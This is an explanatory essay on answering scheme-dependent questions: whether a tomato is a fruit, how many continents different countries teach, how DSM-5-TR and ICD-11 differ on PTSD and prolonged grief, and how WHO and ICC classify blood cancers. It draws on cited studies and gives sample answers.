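Some users have two purposes. A Spanish producer who sells carrot jam at home and exports it to the United States can rely on the EU directive, which counts carrots as fruit, for the jars sold in Spain. The directive does not determine the American duty, so the producer should not copy "fruit" from the jar onto the customs form. The model should answer the labelling and customs questions separately.

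Knowing the user's purpose may not be enough to choose a scheme, since an importer also has to say which country's tariff applies. If the user could realistically be asking because of an allergy, the answer should be safe to rely on for that purpose, even if another is more likely. Leaving out a sentence about peanut allergy could harm a guest, while a pupil who doesn't need it would only spend a few seconds reading it.

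### "Is a tomato a fruit?" for four purposes

Here is how a model could answer the same question for four users.

- A pupil revising for a biology test: "Yes. In botany, a fruit is the part of a plant that contains the seeds and helps to spread them. Cucumbers are fruits too."
- Someone planning a fruit salad for dessert: "Not for this. Cooks treat tomatoes as a vegetable, and your guests would probably be surprised to find them in a fruit salad."
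- Someone importing fresh tomatoes into the United States: "The Supreme Court classed them as vegetables in 1893, but under a tariff that is no longer in force. Your duty depends on the entry for tomatoes in the current US tariff, so check that before you file."
- A producer who wants to sell tomato jam in Ireland: "Yes, EU jam rules count tomatoes as fruit. You can call it jam if it meets the other requirements, including at least 450 grams of tomato pulp or purée per kilogram. You can't mix tomatoes with other fruit in a product sold as 'extra jam'."

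The cook doesn't need to hear about botany, and the answer has no official scheme to name because no authority maintains the kitchen meaning of "fruit". For the importer, a model with access to the current tariff should look up the entry and give its date. The 10% rate in the court case is a duty from 1883, so the model shouldn't give it as the current rate.

The pupil and the jam producer both get a "yes", but under different schemes. For a carrot, the pupil would get a "no" and the producer would still get a "yes", so carrots are a better test of whether a model distinguishes botany from jam law.

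## Using the user's country and language: the continents

A model can usually say whether a tomato is a fruit once it knows what the user will do with the answer. For the number of continents, it may also need to know the user's country, because the right answer to the same homework question may be "seven" for a pupil in Leeds and "six" for one in Buenos Aires.

### The models and who uses them

| Model | Continents | Who uses it |
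|---|---|---|
| Seven | Africa, Antarctica, Asia, Europe, North America, South America, Australia (or Oceania) | Schools in England, the United States and most other English-speaking countries |
| Six, with one America | Africa, America, Antarctica, Asia, Europe, Oceania | Schools in Argentina, much of Latin America and parts of southern Europe |
| Six, with Eurasia | Africa, Antarctica, Eurasia, North America, South America, Oceania | Russia and some of Eastern Europe |
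| Five, inhabited only | Africa, America, Asia, Europe, Oceania | The Olympic movement, whose flag has five rings |
| Five, with one America and Eurasia | Africa, America, Antarctica, Eurasia, Oceania | Some geographers |
| Four | Afro-Eurasia, America, Antarctica, Oceania | People who count each unbroken landmass and ignore canals |

The evidence for teaching seven continents is strongest in England. The *National curriculum in England* (2013) requires schools to teach pupils aged about five to seven to "name and locate the world's 7 continents and 5 oceans". This curriculum doesn't cover the rest of the United Kingdom. The United States has no national curriculum, but National Geographic's *Continent*, a teaching resource for grades 5 and up, also counts seven.

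The evidence for Argentina comes from classroom materials. *Identidad y gobierno*, a unit from the school publisher Santillana, lists six continents, with America as one of them. *División Continental Actual* (Valiente, 2022), a handout for a secondary school class, has pupils map the same six and reprints an article from the newspaper Clarín, which says that South American countries, Spain, Italy, France, Belgium, Portugal and Greece teach this "traditional" version. In a worksheet from Chile's Ministerio de Educación, pupils place América on a map beside Africa, Europe, Asia and Oceania. The worksheet doesn't give the number of continents, so it fits both the six-continent model with one America and the five inhabited continents.

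The evidence for Eurasia is weaker. Universe Today's *How Many Continents Are There?* says that people in Russia, Eastern Europe and Japan count Europe and Asia as one continent, but it is a popular science article, and a Russian or Japanese textbook would be better evidence.

Even when the user's country is known, it may not be clear which number they learned. Clarín puts Portugal among the countries with six continents, but Ciberdúvidas, a Portuguese site about language, says that schools there teach five and count Antarctica as part of Oceania. That undated answer itself supports six, the number in most of the atlases its writer checked. Mexico may also differ from Argentina. In a BBC Mundo article, Álvaro Sánchez Crispín, a geographer at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, says that geography textbooks vary from Patagonia to Mexico's northern border, and that seven has been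 the convention for only 30 or 40 years. A parent and child may therefore have learned different numbers.

The number alone doesn't identify the model, since "six" and "five" each have more than one meaning. This affects other questions as well:

| Question | Seven | Six, with one America | Six, with Eurasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which continent is the largest? | Asia | Asia | Eurasia |
| Which is the second largest? | Africa | America | Africa |
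| Which continent is Brazil in? | South America | America | South America |
| Which continent is Kenya in? | Africa | Africa | Africa |

Asia covers about 44.6 million square kilometres, the two Americas together about 42.0 million, and Africa about 30.4 million. Counting America as one of six continents and then calling Africa the second largest therefore mixes two schemes. The question about Kenya has the same answer in all three schemes, so an AI can answer it without knowing where the user lives.

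### The United Nations regions

People who want a neutral answer often turn to the United Nations. The UN Statistics Division's *Standard Country or Area Codes for Statistical Use*, usually called M49, has six top-level regions: Africa, the Americas, Antarctica, Asia, Europe and Oceania. This list doesn't support Clarín's claim that the UN recognises five continents.

These names match the six-continent model with one America, but some borders differ. M49 puts each country in only one region, so all of Russia is in Eastern Europe, including Vladivostok on the Pacific coast. A pupil who has learned that Europe ends at the Ural Mountains would put Vladivostok in Asia. M49 also puts Türkiye, Cyprus and Georgia in Western Asia, although some other UN bodies put Cyprus and Georgia in Europe.

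In a paper on country names and groupings, the UN Statistics Division (2014) says that its large regions follow the continents only "to the extent possible". It draws the smaller regions partly to make their populations more alike in size and circumstances. The Division says it assigns countries to groups "for statistical convenience" and that the groups imply nothing about a country's political or other affiliation.

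M49 is the right scheme for someone working with UN data. Under it, Europe had about 745 million people in 2021, including those in Siberia. Encyclopedias commonly give Europe's area as about 10 million square kilometres, which has to exclude Siberia because Russia alone covers about 17 million. A user who divides that population by that area to get Europe's density will have mixed two definitions of Europe. For a pupil who asks how many continents there are, "the UN says six" would be misleading, because the UN Statistics Division never set out to answer that question.

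### Why geology does not settle the count

In the BBC Mundo article, the Argentine geologist Graciela Argüello says that science has established where the plates of the Earth's rigid outer shell end, whereas "continent" is more a term of political geography. The plates move slowly against one another, and some carry only ocean floor. Argüello considers it an accident whether a plate has a continent as a "passenger". Geology may therefore not provide the answer a user expects from it when asking how many continents there really are.

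Sánchez Crispín points out that North and South America are on separate plates and that Europe is, geologically, a peninsula of Asia. Both points favour the six-continent model with Eurasia. But India and Arabia also have their own plates, and none of the models above counts either as a continent. Anyone who uses plates to separate the Americas has to explain why the same rule doesn't apply to India.

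Another approach is to look at the crust, which is thicker under continents than under oceans. Geologists also consider an area's height, its types of rock, and whether it has clear limits and is large enough, though size still needs a cut-off. Some scientists count Zealandia, a mostly submerged area of crust around New Zealand, as another continent. Other research might lower the number. According to El Cronista's *¿Cuántos continentes realmente hay en la Tierra?*, a University of Derby study found that the North American and Eurasian plates have not yet separated. The newspaper took its account from a magazine, so it is weak evidence for what the researchers concluded.

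Argüello's list of continents gives a total of five to eight, depending on whether one divides America into three and Eurasia into two. The others are Africa, Oceania and Antarctica. Even if geologists agreed on a number, a teacher in Leeds would still mark homework by the English curriculum.

### Signals of where the user is

To choose a model of the continents, an AI needs to know the user's locale. It may have several signals, which differ in how easily they mislead. From most to least reliable, they are:

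1. **A stated country.** "I'm at school in Argentina" leaves little room for error. The country has to be the user's own, though. Someone who writes "I'm doing a project about Argentina" could be anywhere.
2. **A named school system or exam.** A mention of GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16, suggests England. But schools abroad also offer British exams, so this is weaker evidence of where the user lives.
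3. **Account region.** This may be the country where the user opened the account or pays for it. It can be out of date after a move, and a family may share one account across two countries.
4. **Spelling and units.** "Colour" suggests British English, which people also learn in India, Nigeria and much of Europe. Kilometres rule out very little. In Spanish, a verb form such as *tenés* ("you have") points towards Argentina, Uruguay or parts of Central America, but people keep their way of speaking when they emigrate.
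5. **Prompt language.** This is the easiest signal to detect and the least informative about place.

The signals are ranked as evidence of where the user is, based on a judgement about how each can go wrong. Occasionally something else matters more than location. If a pupil in Buenos Aires is preparing for a British geography exam, the model should use the exam's list of continents, because the examiner will use it too. When there is no such conflict, a stated country should override every signal ranked below it.

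Language is weak evidence because many languages are spoken in more than one country. Spanish is a main language in about twenty, and their textbooks don't all agree, if Sánchez Crispín is right. Many people also write in a language other than the main one where they live. A child in Texas may ask in Spanish because the family speaks it at home, while the teacher expects seven continents. A student in Buenos Aires may ask in English out of habit, or because the assignment is for an English class.

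Spanish text can also mislead, even when it comes from the user's own country. An article in El Cronista, a Buenos Aires newspaper, says that schools traditionally teach seven continents, contrary to the Argentine classroom materials. A model that retrieves this article for an Argentine pupil will find the wrong number.

Software developers have long recorded language and region separately. Yarn's *un-m49*, the documentation for a small software package, explains that the tag "en-GB" combines English with a code for Great Britain, while "es-419" means Spanish as used in Latin America and the Caribbean. Because 419 is the M49 code for that whole region, "es-419" doesn't show whether a user is in Mexico or Argentina. A tag may also reflect only how the user likes text to appear. For example, someone who went to school in Chile may set their phone to American English.

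People who ask in Spanish are more likely than people who ask in English to have learned that America is one continent. When language is the only clue, it is reasonable to use it to choose which number of continents to give first, provided the answer also identifies who counts that way. Audits have measured how much the prompt language changes models' answers, but the size of that effect would not show whether the changes suit the user.

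### Three prompts about the same continents

Suppose someone asks in English, "How many continents are there?", and the model knows nothing else about the person. A good answer would be, "Seven, as schools in most English-speaking countries teach: Africa, Antarctica, Asia, Australia, Europe, North America and South America. Many schools in Latin America and southern Europe teach six, counting North and South America as one."

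The answer gives seven first because it is the most likely match for someone writing in English. Since the language is the only clue to the user's country, the second sentence is there so that an Argentine writing in English can recognise the list they learned.

Now someone asks the same question in Spanish, again with no other clue. The answer, in translation, could be: "Six, as schools in Argentina and many other Spanish-speaking countries teach it: Africa, America, Antarctica, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Schools in the United States and England count North and South America separately, which makes seven."

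The order has changed, but the two answers are consistent. The child in Texas can see from the second that an American teacher will probably want seven continents.

The third prompt is in English and comes from a pupil: "I'm in fifth grade in Córdoba, Argentina. How many continents are there?" The stated country outweighs the language, so the model should answer six: "Argentine schools usually teach six: Africa, America, Antarctica, Asia, Europe and Oceania. They count North and South America as one continent." The model doesn't need to describe the other conventions. If the pupil attends a bilingual school with a British programme, the words "Argentine schools usually teach" give them a reason to check. If they had mentioned that programme, the model should have answered seven.

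The same pupil might ask which continent Argentina is in. The usual answer in England would be "South America", and M49 also lists Argentina there. In an Argentine classroom, the expected answer may include two continents. Law 26.651, in Consejo Salta's *Ley 26651 y Decreto 1630/2010. Educación. Mapa Bicontinental. Su incorporación* (2010), requires schools at every level to use a "bicontinental" map that shows the Antarctic sector in its real proportion to the rest of the country. Hacemos Escuela (2023), teaching material from Córdoba province, defines a bicontinental country as one whose sovereignty or government extends over two continents.

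The answer "America and Antarctica" depends on Argentina's claim to own part of Antarctica, as well as on how the land is divided into continents. Britain and Chile claim some of the same area. The model can tell the pupil that the course will expect this answer, but it should add that Argentina's claim is disputed.

### The objection about different facts for different countries

Some people will object if an AI tells children in England that there are seven continents and children in Argentina that there are six. They might say that a fact should not depend on where someone lives. If a model adapts its answer to the local curriculum here, it might also do so when a government puts something false in its textbooks.

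An AI can give different answers in England and Argentina without contradicting itself if it names the scheme each time. "English schools teach seven continents" and "Argentine schools usually teach six" are both true in either country. Pupils in the two countries also agree about the land itself. The lists differ only because the Argentine one combines North and South America and uses "Oceania" for the continent the English one calls "Australia".

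One way to check whether a model is adapting the scheme or the facts to the user's country is to say the user lives in Argentina and ask how many continents children in England are taught. The answer should still be seven, and six would be a factual mistake.

The reply also applies only to the choice of a category when the facts are the same, so it wouldn't justify a model repeating a false population figure because it appears in a national textbook. The model could report the textbook's figure but would also have to say that it is wrong. The Antarctic claim needs similar care, since "according to Argentine law" identifies whose position it is but leaves out that other countries disagree.

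The reply fails when the answer doesn't name its scheme. On their own, "there are seven continents" and "there are six continents" contradict each other. Two cousins in Leeds and Buenos Aires who compare these answers will reasonably conclude that one is wrong, because nothing in either answer shows that their schools count differently. The problem gets worse if someone reuses the answer. A teacher in Buenos Aires might put "six" in the answer key for a quiz shared with a school in Leeds, and the English pupils would lose marks for giving the answer their curriculum requires.

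## Mental disorders under DSM-5-TR and ICD-11

Knowing the user's country helps less in choosing a psychiatric manual than in choosing a list of continents, because clinicians in the same country may use different manuals. DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 share many diagnosis names, including "post-traumatic stress disorder" and "prolonged grief disorder", but have different criteria for them, so a person can have a disorder under one manual and not the other.

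### Who issues each manual and who uses it

The American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5-TR in 2022. It covers only mental disorders and gives explicit criteria for most of them, often with a minimum number of symptoms. WHO's ICD-11 covers every kind of disease, and member states use it to report health statistics. *Wherefrom and Whither PD?*, which compares how the two treat personality disorder, traces many of their differences to the manuals' different purposes. WHO needs wording that general health workers can apply in countries with very few psychiatrists.

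ICD-11 gives only short descriptions of mental disorders. WHO published a separate manual with fuller diagnostic requirements in March 2024, according to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*. A model applying ICD-11 to a patient should use that manual where it can.

In the United States, clinicians usually diagnose with the DSM but bill with codes from ICD-10-CM, the American adaptation of ICD-10. The National Center for Health Statistics maintains these codes and updates them every 1 October, according to AOA's *ICD-10 & ICD-11 Updates*, a page for osteopathic physicians. DSM-5-TR lists the matching code for each of its diagnoses, so an ICD code on an American record doesn't show that the clinician used ICD criteria. A model should assume that the diagnosis came from the DSM unless the record shows otherwise.

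### ICD-11 adoption and the next DSM

ICD-11 came into effect on 1 January 2022, but many countries still use ICD-10. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) says 132 countries are "at various stages of implementation", which can range from translation to routine use. Dublin Core, an organisation for metadata standards, gives the same total for May 2024, when only 14 countries had begun to collect or report data with ICD-11.

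WHO stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018, but its *ICD-11 Implementation* says countries can keep using ICD-10 for as long as necessary, with no penalty. Brazil aims to switch nationwide by 2027, and Australia and South Korea by 2031, according to *ICD-11 and diabetes*. Stausberg, Bartkowski and colleagues were still arguing for Germany to switch in September 2026, in *A case for the introduction of the ICD-11 in Germany*. The NHS's *Terminology and Classifications* lists ICD-10 as mandatory in England, with ICD-11 expected to replace it within five years. The United States may not switch before 2027, according to Psychiatric Times' *Why Global Integration Is Essential for the Future of DSM* (2026).

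These dates apply to official coding and statistics. A psychiatrist in a country that still codes with ICD-10 may already diagnose patients using the ICD-11 criteria. "The ICD diagnosis" is therefore ambiguous, and an answer should specify the revision.

The DSM may change too. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced five papers about the next edition on 28 January. They propose that clinicians assess four things:

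- the patient's circumstances, including culture, income and daily functioning
- biological factors, including biomarkers
- diagnoses, at different levels of detail and severity
- symptoms that occur across many disorders

The roadmap also includes a proposed new name for the DSM, the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. None of this changes the criteria in DSM-5-TR, so a model shouldn't present the roadmap as current practice. John Miller, a psychiatrist and the editor-in-chief of Psychiatric Times, would go further and merge the DSM into the future ICD-12, leaving a single manual. So far this is only his own proposal.

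### Post-traumatic stress disorder and complex PTSD

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can follow an extremely threatening event, such as an assault or a serious accident. Both DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 require symptoms that persist and interfere with the person's life, but they differ in which symptoms count and how many a diagnosis requires.

| Requirement | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms on the list | 20, in four clusters | 6, in three clusters |
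| Re-experiencing the event | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| Avoiding reminders | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| Negative changes in thinking and mood | At least 2 | None |
| Heightened arousal, or a sense of threat | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| Duration | More than a month | Several weeks |

A PTSD diagnosis requires at least six symptoms under the DSM and three under ICD-11, but ICD-11 has a narrower list of re-experiencing symptoms. Someone who has distressing memories of a car crash, but no nightmares or flashbacks, can meet the re-experiencing requirement in the DSM and may fail it in ICD-11. Someone else who has flashbacks, avoids driving and startles easily, but has no change in mood, has enough symptoms for ICD-11 but too few for the DSM.

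Pettrich, Nesterko and Glaesmer (2025), in *The prevalence of traumatic experiences and PTSD according to DSM-5 and ICD-11*, applied the DSM-5 and ICD-11 criteria for PTSD to a representative 2016 survey of 2,404 German adults. DSM-5 is the edition before DSM-5-TR and has the same PTSD criteria for adults. Under each manual, 113 people (4.7%) had probable PTSD, but the matching rates conceal disagreement about which people had it. Only 48.68% of those who had probable PTSD under at least one manual had it under both, which works out to 74 people under both and 39 under each manual alone.

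Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.62. It was lower for re-experiencing alone, at 0.57, which is consistent with the narrower ICD-11 list. The study used a questionnaire written for DSM-5 and took six of its items to represent ICD-11, which may account for some of the disagreement. A questionnaire can also identify only probable cases.

The gap differs in other samples. Alpay (2026) gave 483 Syrian refugees in Türkiye a separate questionnaire for each manual and found probable PTSD in 26.9% under DSM-5 and 21.9% under ICD-11 (*Are DSM‐5 and ICD‐11 posttraumatic stress disorder measures assessing the same construct?*). *A comparison of ICD-11 and DSM-5 criteria of PTSD* covers two groups of Chinese adolescents. In the group from a vocational school, 69 of 559 had PTSD under DSM-5 and 69 had it under ICD-11, but only 51 had it under both. No fixed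 correction will convert a rate under one manual into a rate under the other.

ICD-11 also has a separate diagnosis of complex PTSD for people who meet the requirements for PTSD and have lasting problems with controlling their emotions, with their view of themselves and with relationships. A person can't receive both diagnoses. DSM-5-TR doesn't include complex PTSD, but many people with that diagnosis would meet the DSM criteria for PTSD.

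Leaving out complex PTSD can distort a comparison of DSM and ICD-11 rates. In *Prevalence and discriminant validity of PTSD and CPTSD in a community sample*, a study of 296 young people with refugee backgrounds in Sweden, 24.1% had probable PTSD under DSM-5 and 7.1% under ICD-11. Another 10.8% had complex PTSD under ICD-11, which brings its total to about 18%. Without them, the DSM rate looks more than three times as high. A crosswalk has to map DSM PTSD to both ICD-11 diagnoses, and some people with DSM PTSD will fall under neither.

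### Prolonged grief disorder

Both manuals now include prolonged grief disorder, a severe and disabling grief that doesn't ease with time. Both require longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, impairment (the DSM also accepts significant distress), and a reaction that clearly exceeds what the person's culture would expect. There are two main differences for adults:

- **Time.** DSM-5-TR requires at least 12 months since the death. ICD-11 requires grief that has lasted an unusually long time, with a minimum of more than six months.
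- **Further symptoms.** DSM-5-TR requires at least three from a list of eight, nearly every day for at least the last month. ICD-11 requires intense emotional pain and gives ten examples, but sets no number.

The DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 symptom lists for prolonged grief disorder both include emotional numbness and a sense of having lost part of oneself, but only DSM-5-TR lists loneliness and only ICD-11 lists guilt. For children and adolescents, DSM-5-TR uses the same six-month period as ICD-11, so the difference in duration mainly affects adults.

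Treml, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, applied both manuals' criteria to 1,062 bereaved people from a representative German survey, who completed a questionnaire covering both sets of symptoms. The disorder's prevalence was 4.7% (50 people) under DSM-5-TR and 5.4% (57 people) under ICD-11. Forty-one people met both sets of criteria, 16 met only ICD-11's and 9 met only DSM-5-TR's, giving a kappa of 0.75 for agreement between the two.

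Some people met only the DSM criteria, even though these appear stricter on both time and symptoms, because of how the researchers first read ICD-11's six-month requirement. They required the *feelings* to have lasted that long. When they instead required only that six months had passed since the *death*, everyone who met the DSM criteria also met ICD-11's. Reading that one sentence differently raised the ICD-11 rate for the same people to 6.8%, with 22 people meeting only the ICD-11 criteria.

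Treml and colleagues consider the minimum ICD-11 criteria too liberal. When they also required three further symptoms, as the DSM does, the ICD-11 rate fell to 4.7%, the same as the DSM's, but ten people still met only the ICD-11 criteria and ten others met only the DSM's. Supporters of ICD-11's approach reply that simple descriptions without strict counts are easier to apply across cultures and miss fewer cases. The German study can't settle this argument. It shows who met each set of criteria, but no clinician interviewed the participants, so it doesn't show who needed treatment.

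The gap may be wider among people already in psychiatric care. In *Prolonged grief disorder in an inpatient psychiatric sample*, a study of 101 bereaved inpatients, 10.89% had the disorder under DSM-5-TR. Under ICD-11 the figure was 16.83% or 22.77%, depending on how strictly the researchers counted symptoms in an interview. The DSM figure came from a different instrument, which may account for part of the difference.

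### Personality disorder and gaming disorder

DSM-5-TR classifies personality disorder into ten types, including borderline, narcissistic and avoidant. ICD-11 instead has a single diagnosis, personality disorder, which a clinician rates as mild, moderate or severe. The clinician can then add traits, such as detachment or disinhibition, and may note a "borderline pattern".

A crosswalk can't fully convert a DSM-5-TR personality disorder diagnosis into an ICD-11 one, or the reverse. "Narcissistic personality disorder" on an American record doesn't specify severity, so the full ICD-11 diagnosis requires more information about the patient. "Moderate personality disorder" likewise doesn't specify the DSM type. DSM-5-TR includes an alternative model based on impairment and traits in a separate section, but the ten types remain its standard diagnoses. An AI model that calls the DSM "dimensional"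 because of this alternative would mislead an American clinician.

The manuals differ on whether gaming disorder is an official diagnosis. ICD-11 includes it, and Achab (2025), in *The inclusion of Gambling and other behavioral addictions in the addictions chapter*, describes this as part of a wider move to treat some behaviours as addictions. The diagnosis applies when a person has lost control over gaming, gives it priority over other activities and continues despite harm. This pattern normally has to last at least 12 months and cause significant distress or impairment. DSM-5-TR lists "internet gaming disorder" only as a condition for further study. Its proposed criteria, which require five of nine signs within 12 months, are intended for research and can't be used to make an official diagnosis.

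A parent who asks "Is gaming addiction a real disorder?" could therefore get a "yes" based on ICD-11 or a "not officially" based on DSM-5-TR. Neither answer establishes whether the child has a problem. The DSM listing may also change. Persistent complex bereavement disorder was in the same section until the American Psychiatric Association replaced it with prolonged grief disorder, which is a full diagnosis.

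### An adult bereaved eight months ago

Suppose a woman's husband died eight months ago. Since then she has longed for him nearly every day, and she feels numb, lonely and unable to believe he is dead. She has stopped working. Her grief goes well beyond what her family and community expect, and a clinician has ruled out depression, PTSD and other explanations.

Under ICD-11, she meets the requirements for prolonged grief disorder because her longing, intense emotional pain and severe impairment have lasted for more than six months. Under DSM-5-TR, she has longing and three of the eight further symptoms (disbelief, numbness and loneliness). She meets every criterion except the one that requires her husband to have died at least 12 months ago.

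The two manuals differ on her case only for a limited time. She would not have had the diagnosis under either manual at five months, and if nothing has changed four months from now, she will have it under both. A model therefore has to use the date of the death to determine whether the choice of manual matters, just as it has to use the reading to determine whether the choice between two glucose cut-offs matters.

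ICD-10 is a third scheme to check because England still uses it for coding. It has no category called prolonged grief disorder, which was new in ICD-11. American authorities added the category to their own version, ICD-10-CM, after DSM-5-TR came out.

Three people ask about this case. The first is the woman, who lives in London and wants to know whether she has prolonged grief disorder. A good answer would be: "You might. Under ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current manual, a clinician can diagnose it after six months. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, requires 12. The NHS still uses the older ICD-10 for its records, so your records may give it a different name. You can ask your GP for help now, whatever the diagnosis is called."

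ICD-11 comes first because the NHS uses the ICD and plans to move to this revision. That is reasonable evidence about her locale, but a psychiatrist in London may still think in terms of the DSM, even though the NHS standard determines which codes go on her record. The answer uses "might" because a model can't establish from her messages alone that she meets the criteria.

The second is a clinician in Boston, who describes the patient and asks whether the diagnosis applies. The model can be more definite with her or him: "The diagnosis doesn't apply yet under DSM-5-TR, which requires 12 months since the death for an adult. She meets the other criteria as you describe them, so you could reassess her then if the symptoms persist. The ICD-10-CM code for prolonged grief disorder shouldn't go on the claim until the diagnosis applies." The clinician may also like to know that ICD-11 would allow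 the diagnosis, but that doesn't change what to put on an American claim.

The third is a researcher comparing studies of prolonged grief who asks whether to count people like her. The answer is that she counts under ICD-11 but not under DSM-5-TR, so the researcher should report the two rates separately. The researcher should also check which questionnaire each study used and whether "six months" means time since the death or the duration of symptoms.

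The researcher should also hear about problems unrelated to the choice of manual. Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, criticises a review that put the rate at about a quarter of people bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic. Six of the review's 13 studies used questionnaires written for earlier definitions of the disorder, some of which leave out symptoms that the current manuals include. At least ten relied on convenience samples, made up of people who were available and willing to take part. Eisma cites an earlier review in which such samples gave a rate of 16%, compared with 5% for random ones. In the German survey, switching manuals changed the rate by about one or two percentage points, so sampling is a bigger problem than the choice of manual.

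### Which manual the model evaluations use

Researchers who test language models on psychiatric diagnosis usually take their answer key from one manual. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) used DSM-5-TR, testing four models from OpenAI and Google on 106 cases from a book of teaching examples for that manual. The best overall result came from OpenAI's o3-pro with an added step in which it compared its candidate diagnoses in pairs. It found 78% of the book's diagnoses, and 78% of the diagnoses it gave matched the book's.

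The prompt specified "DSM-5-TR diagnoses", so the test measures how well a model applies a given manual, not which manual it would use for a patient who names none. ICD-11 results are also missing. If a model had answered "complex PTSD", an ICD-11 diagnosis, the answer key would have had no match.

*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the admission notes of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients in China and scored their answers against ICD-10. The prompt, in Chinese, asked for the most likely diagnosis without naming a manual, which is closer to how a patient would ask. GPT-4.0 did best, exactly matching the hospital's discharge diagnosis in 71.7% of cases. But the published accuracy doesn't separate wrong diagnoses from correct ones given as a DSM or ICD-11 category, because the strict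 scoring would mark both as errors.

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) partly tests two approaches to personality disorder at once, by asking models to name the disorder and separately rate its severity from none to severe. It gave 16 models and model variants seven life stories told by people in Poland. Three of these people had borderline personality disorder, three had narcissistic personality disorder and one was healthy, with diagnoses based on ICD-10.

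The models' accuracy differed greatly between naming the disorder and rating its severity. Across all the models, only 3.5% of attempts at the narcissistic cases named that disorder, but about 41% gave the right severity. For the borderline cases, nearly 98% named the disorder and about 45% gave the right severity. Judging these models only by how well they named the narcissistic type would therefore underestimate how well they rated its severity, which is the rating ICD-11 requires. Seven people are too few to generalise from, and the study did not score answers against the full DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 criteria.

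Some evaluations use neither manual. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, compared models' ratings of 189 interviews with the participants' own answers to a depression questionnaire. Lin combined 11 models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 "raters". Two randomly chosen raters that both ranked participants reasonably well still disagreed 40% of the time on whether a participant screened positive. A difference between a DSM score from one study and an ICD score from another could therefore come mostly from the models, prompts or scoring rather than the manuals.

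Lin also recalls a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and disagreed about the diagnoses. Psychiatrists responded to problems like this with explicit criteria and structured interviews. Explicit criteria help clinicians who use the same manual agree, but they can't remove disagreements caused by differences between manuals.

None of these four evaluations scores the same answers against both DSM-5-TR and ICD-11. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies, 29 of them on screening or diagnosis. They considered the evidence too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use of these models for diagnosis, whichever manual a study had used. Many of the published scores also come from models that their developers have since replaced.

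A model can match one manual perfectly and still miss many cases under the other. In the German PTSD survey, a model that reproduced the DSM-5 result for all 2,404 people would identify only 74 of the 113 people with PTSD under ICD-11 and wrongly add 39 others. Its overall accuracy against ICD-11 would still be about 97%, because most people in the survey had PTSD under neither manual. A diagnostic tool built on one manual could make similar errors in a clinic that uses the other.

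As with the glucose readings, only cases on which the manuals disagree can show which one a model used. If every grief case in a test concerns an adult bereaved two years ago, a model that applies ICD-11's six-month minimum for prolonged grief disorder will score the same as one that applies DSM-5-TR's 12-month minimum for adults.

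## Blood cancers under two classifications of the same year

In psychiatry, country and purpose can help a model choose a classification. A clinician in Boston who files an insurance claim, for example, needs the DSM. Neither helps with some blood cancers. In 2022, two groups of experts each published an international classification of these diseases for everyday diagnosis: the fifth edition of WHO's classification of blood and lymphoid tumours, which is separate from ICD-11, and the International Consensus Classification (ICC). A patient who changes hospitals may therefore be given two names for one illness.

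### How one classification became two

For about twenty years, there was only one classification of blood cancers. When WHO prepared its third edition, published in 2001, its editors wanted the approach that a group of specialists had used for lymphoma. They asked a member of that group, Elaine Jaffe, to lead the work with the Society for Hematopathology, of which she was then president. According to *Classification of Myelodysplastic, Myeloproliferative, and Myelodysplastic/Myeloproliferative Neoplasms*, the society agreed on conditions that also involved its European counterpart. Pathologists, drug companies and regulators then adopted the WHO books as their common language.

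The partnership broke down over the fifth edition. Leaders of the two societies complained that they had too little oversight and that WHO had not followed the formal clinical advisory committee process, in which a panel of outside experts had advised on earlier editions. They endorsed their own committee, which wrote the ICC. WHO's defenders answered that many of the same people had run the old committee for years and that outsiders could not tell how it chose new members, whereas WHO limits its editors' terms.

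So the quarrel was at least partly about who should write the classification. *A practical approach on the classifications of myeloid neoplasms and acute leukemia* (Xiao, Nardi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two classifications rule by rule and finds them mostly in agreement. Robert Hasserjian, one of the four who wrote the paper, also co-wrote the ICC.

### Blasts and the 20% threshold

Blasts are immature blood cells. In acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), they build up instead of maturing. In myelodysplastic syndrome (MDS), the bone marrow produces abnormal-looking cells, and too few healthy ones reach the blood. Some patients with MDS later develop AML. WHO now calls MDS "myelodysplastic neoplasms" but has kept the abbreviation.

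Pathologists separate the two diseases largely by the percentage of blasts in the marrow or blood. In 2001, WHO set the main threshold for AML at 20%, down from 30% in the older French-American-British (FAB) classification. A few genetic changes were already enough for a diagnosis of AML at any blast count, because they are reliable markers of the disease.

In 2022 both groups relaxed the threshold for many more genetic changes, but by different amounts. The ICC generally requires at least 10% blasts. WHO requires only "increased" blasts, which usually means at least 5% in the marrow or 2% in the blood, although Xiao and colleagues see no clear evidence for any particular figure. For patients without such a change, both schemes still require at least 20% blasts to diagnose AML. Below that, WHO still diagnoses MDS, while the ICC puts adults with 10–19% blasts in an overlap category called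 "MDS/AML".

### Two patients

Suppose two adults have low blood counts. One has 14% blasts in the marrow and no genetic change that defines a category. The other has 7% blasts and a mutation in the NPM1 gene, one of the changes that can define AML. The table adds three more combinations.

| Marrow blasts | Defining genetic change | WHO, fifth edition | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | None | MDS with increased blasts-1 | MDS with excess blasts |
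| **14%** | **None** | **MDS with increased blasts-2** | **MDS/AML** |
| 25% | None | AML | AML |
| **7%** | **NPM1 mutation** | **AML with NPM1 mutation** | **MDS with excess blasts** |
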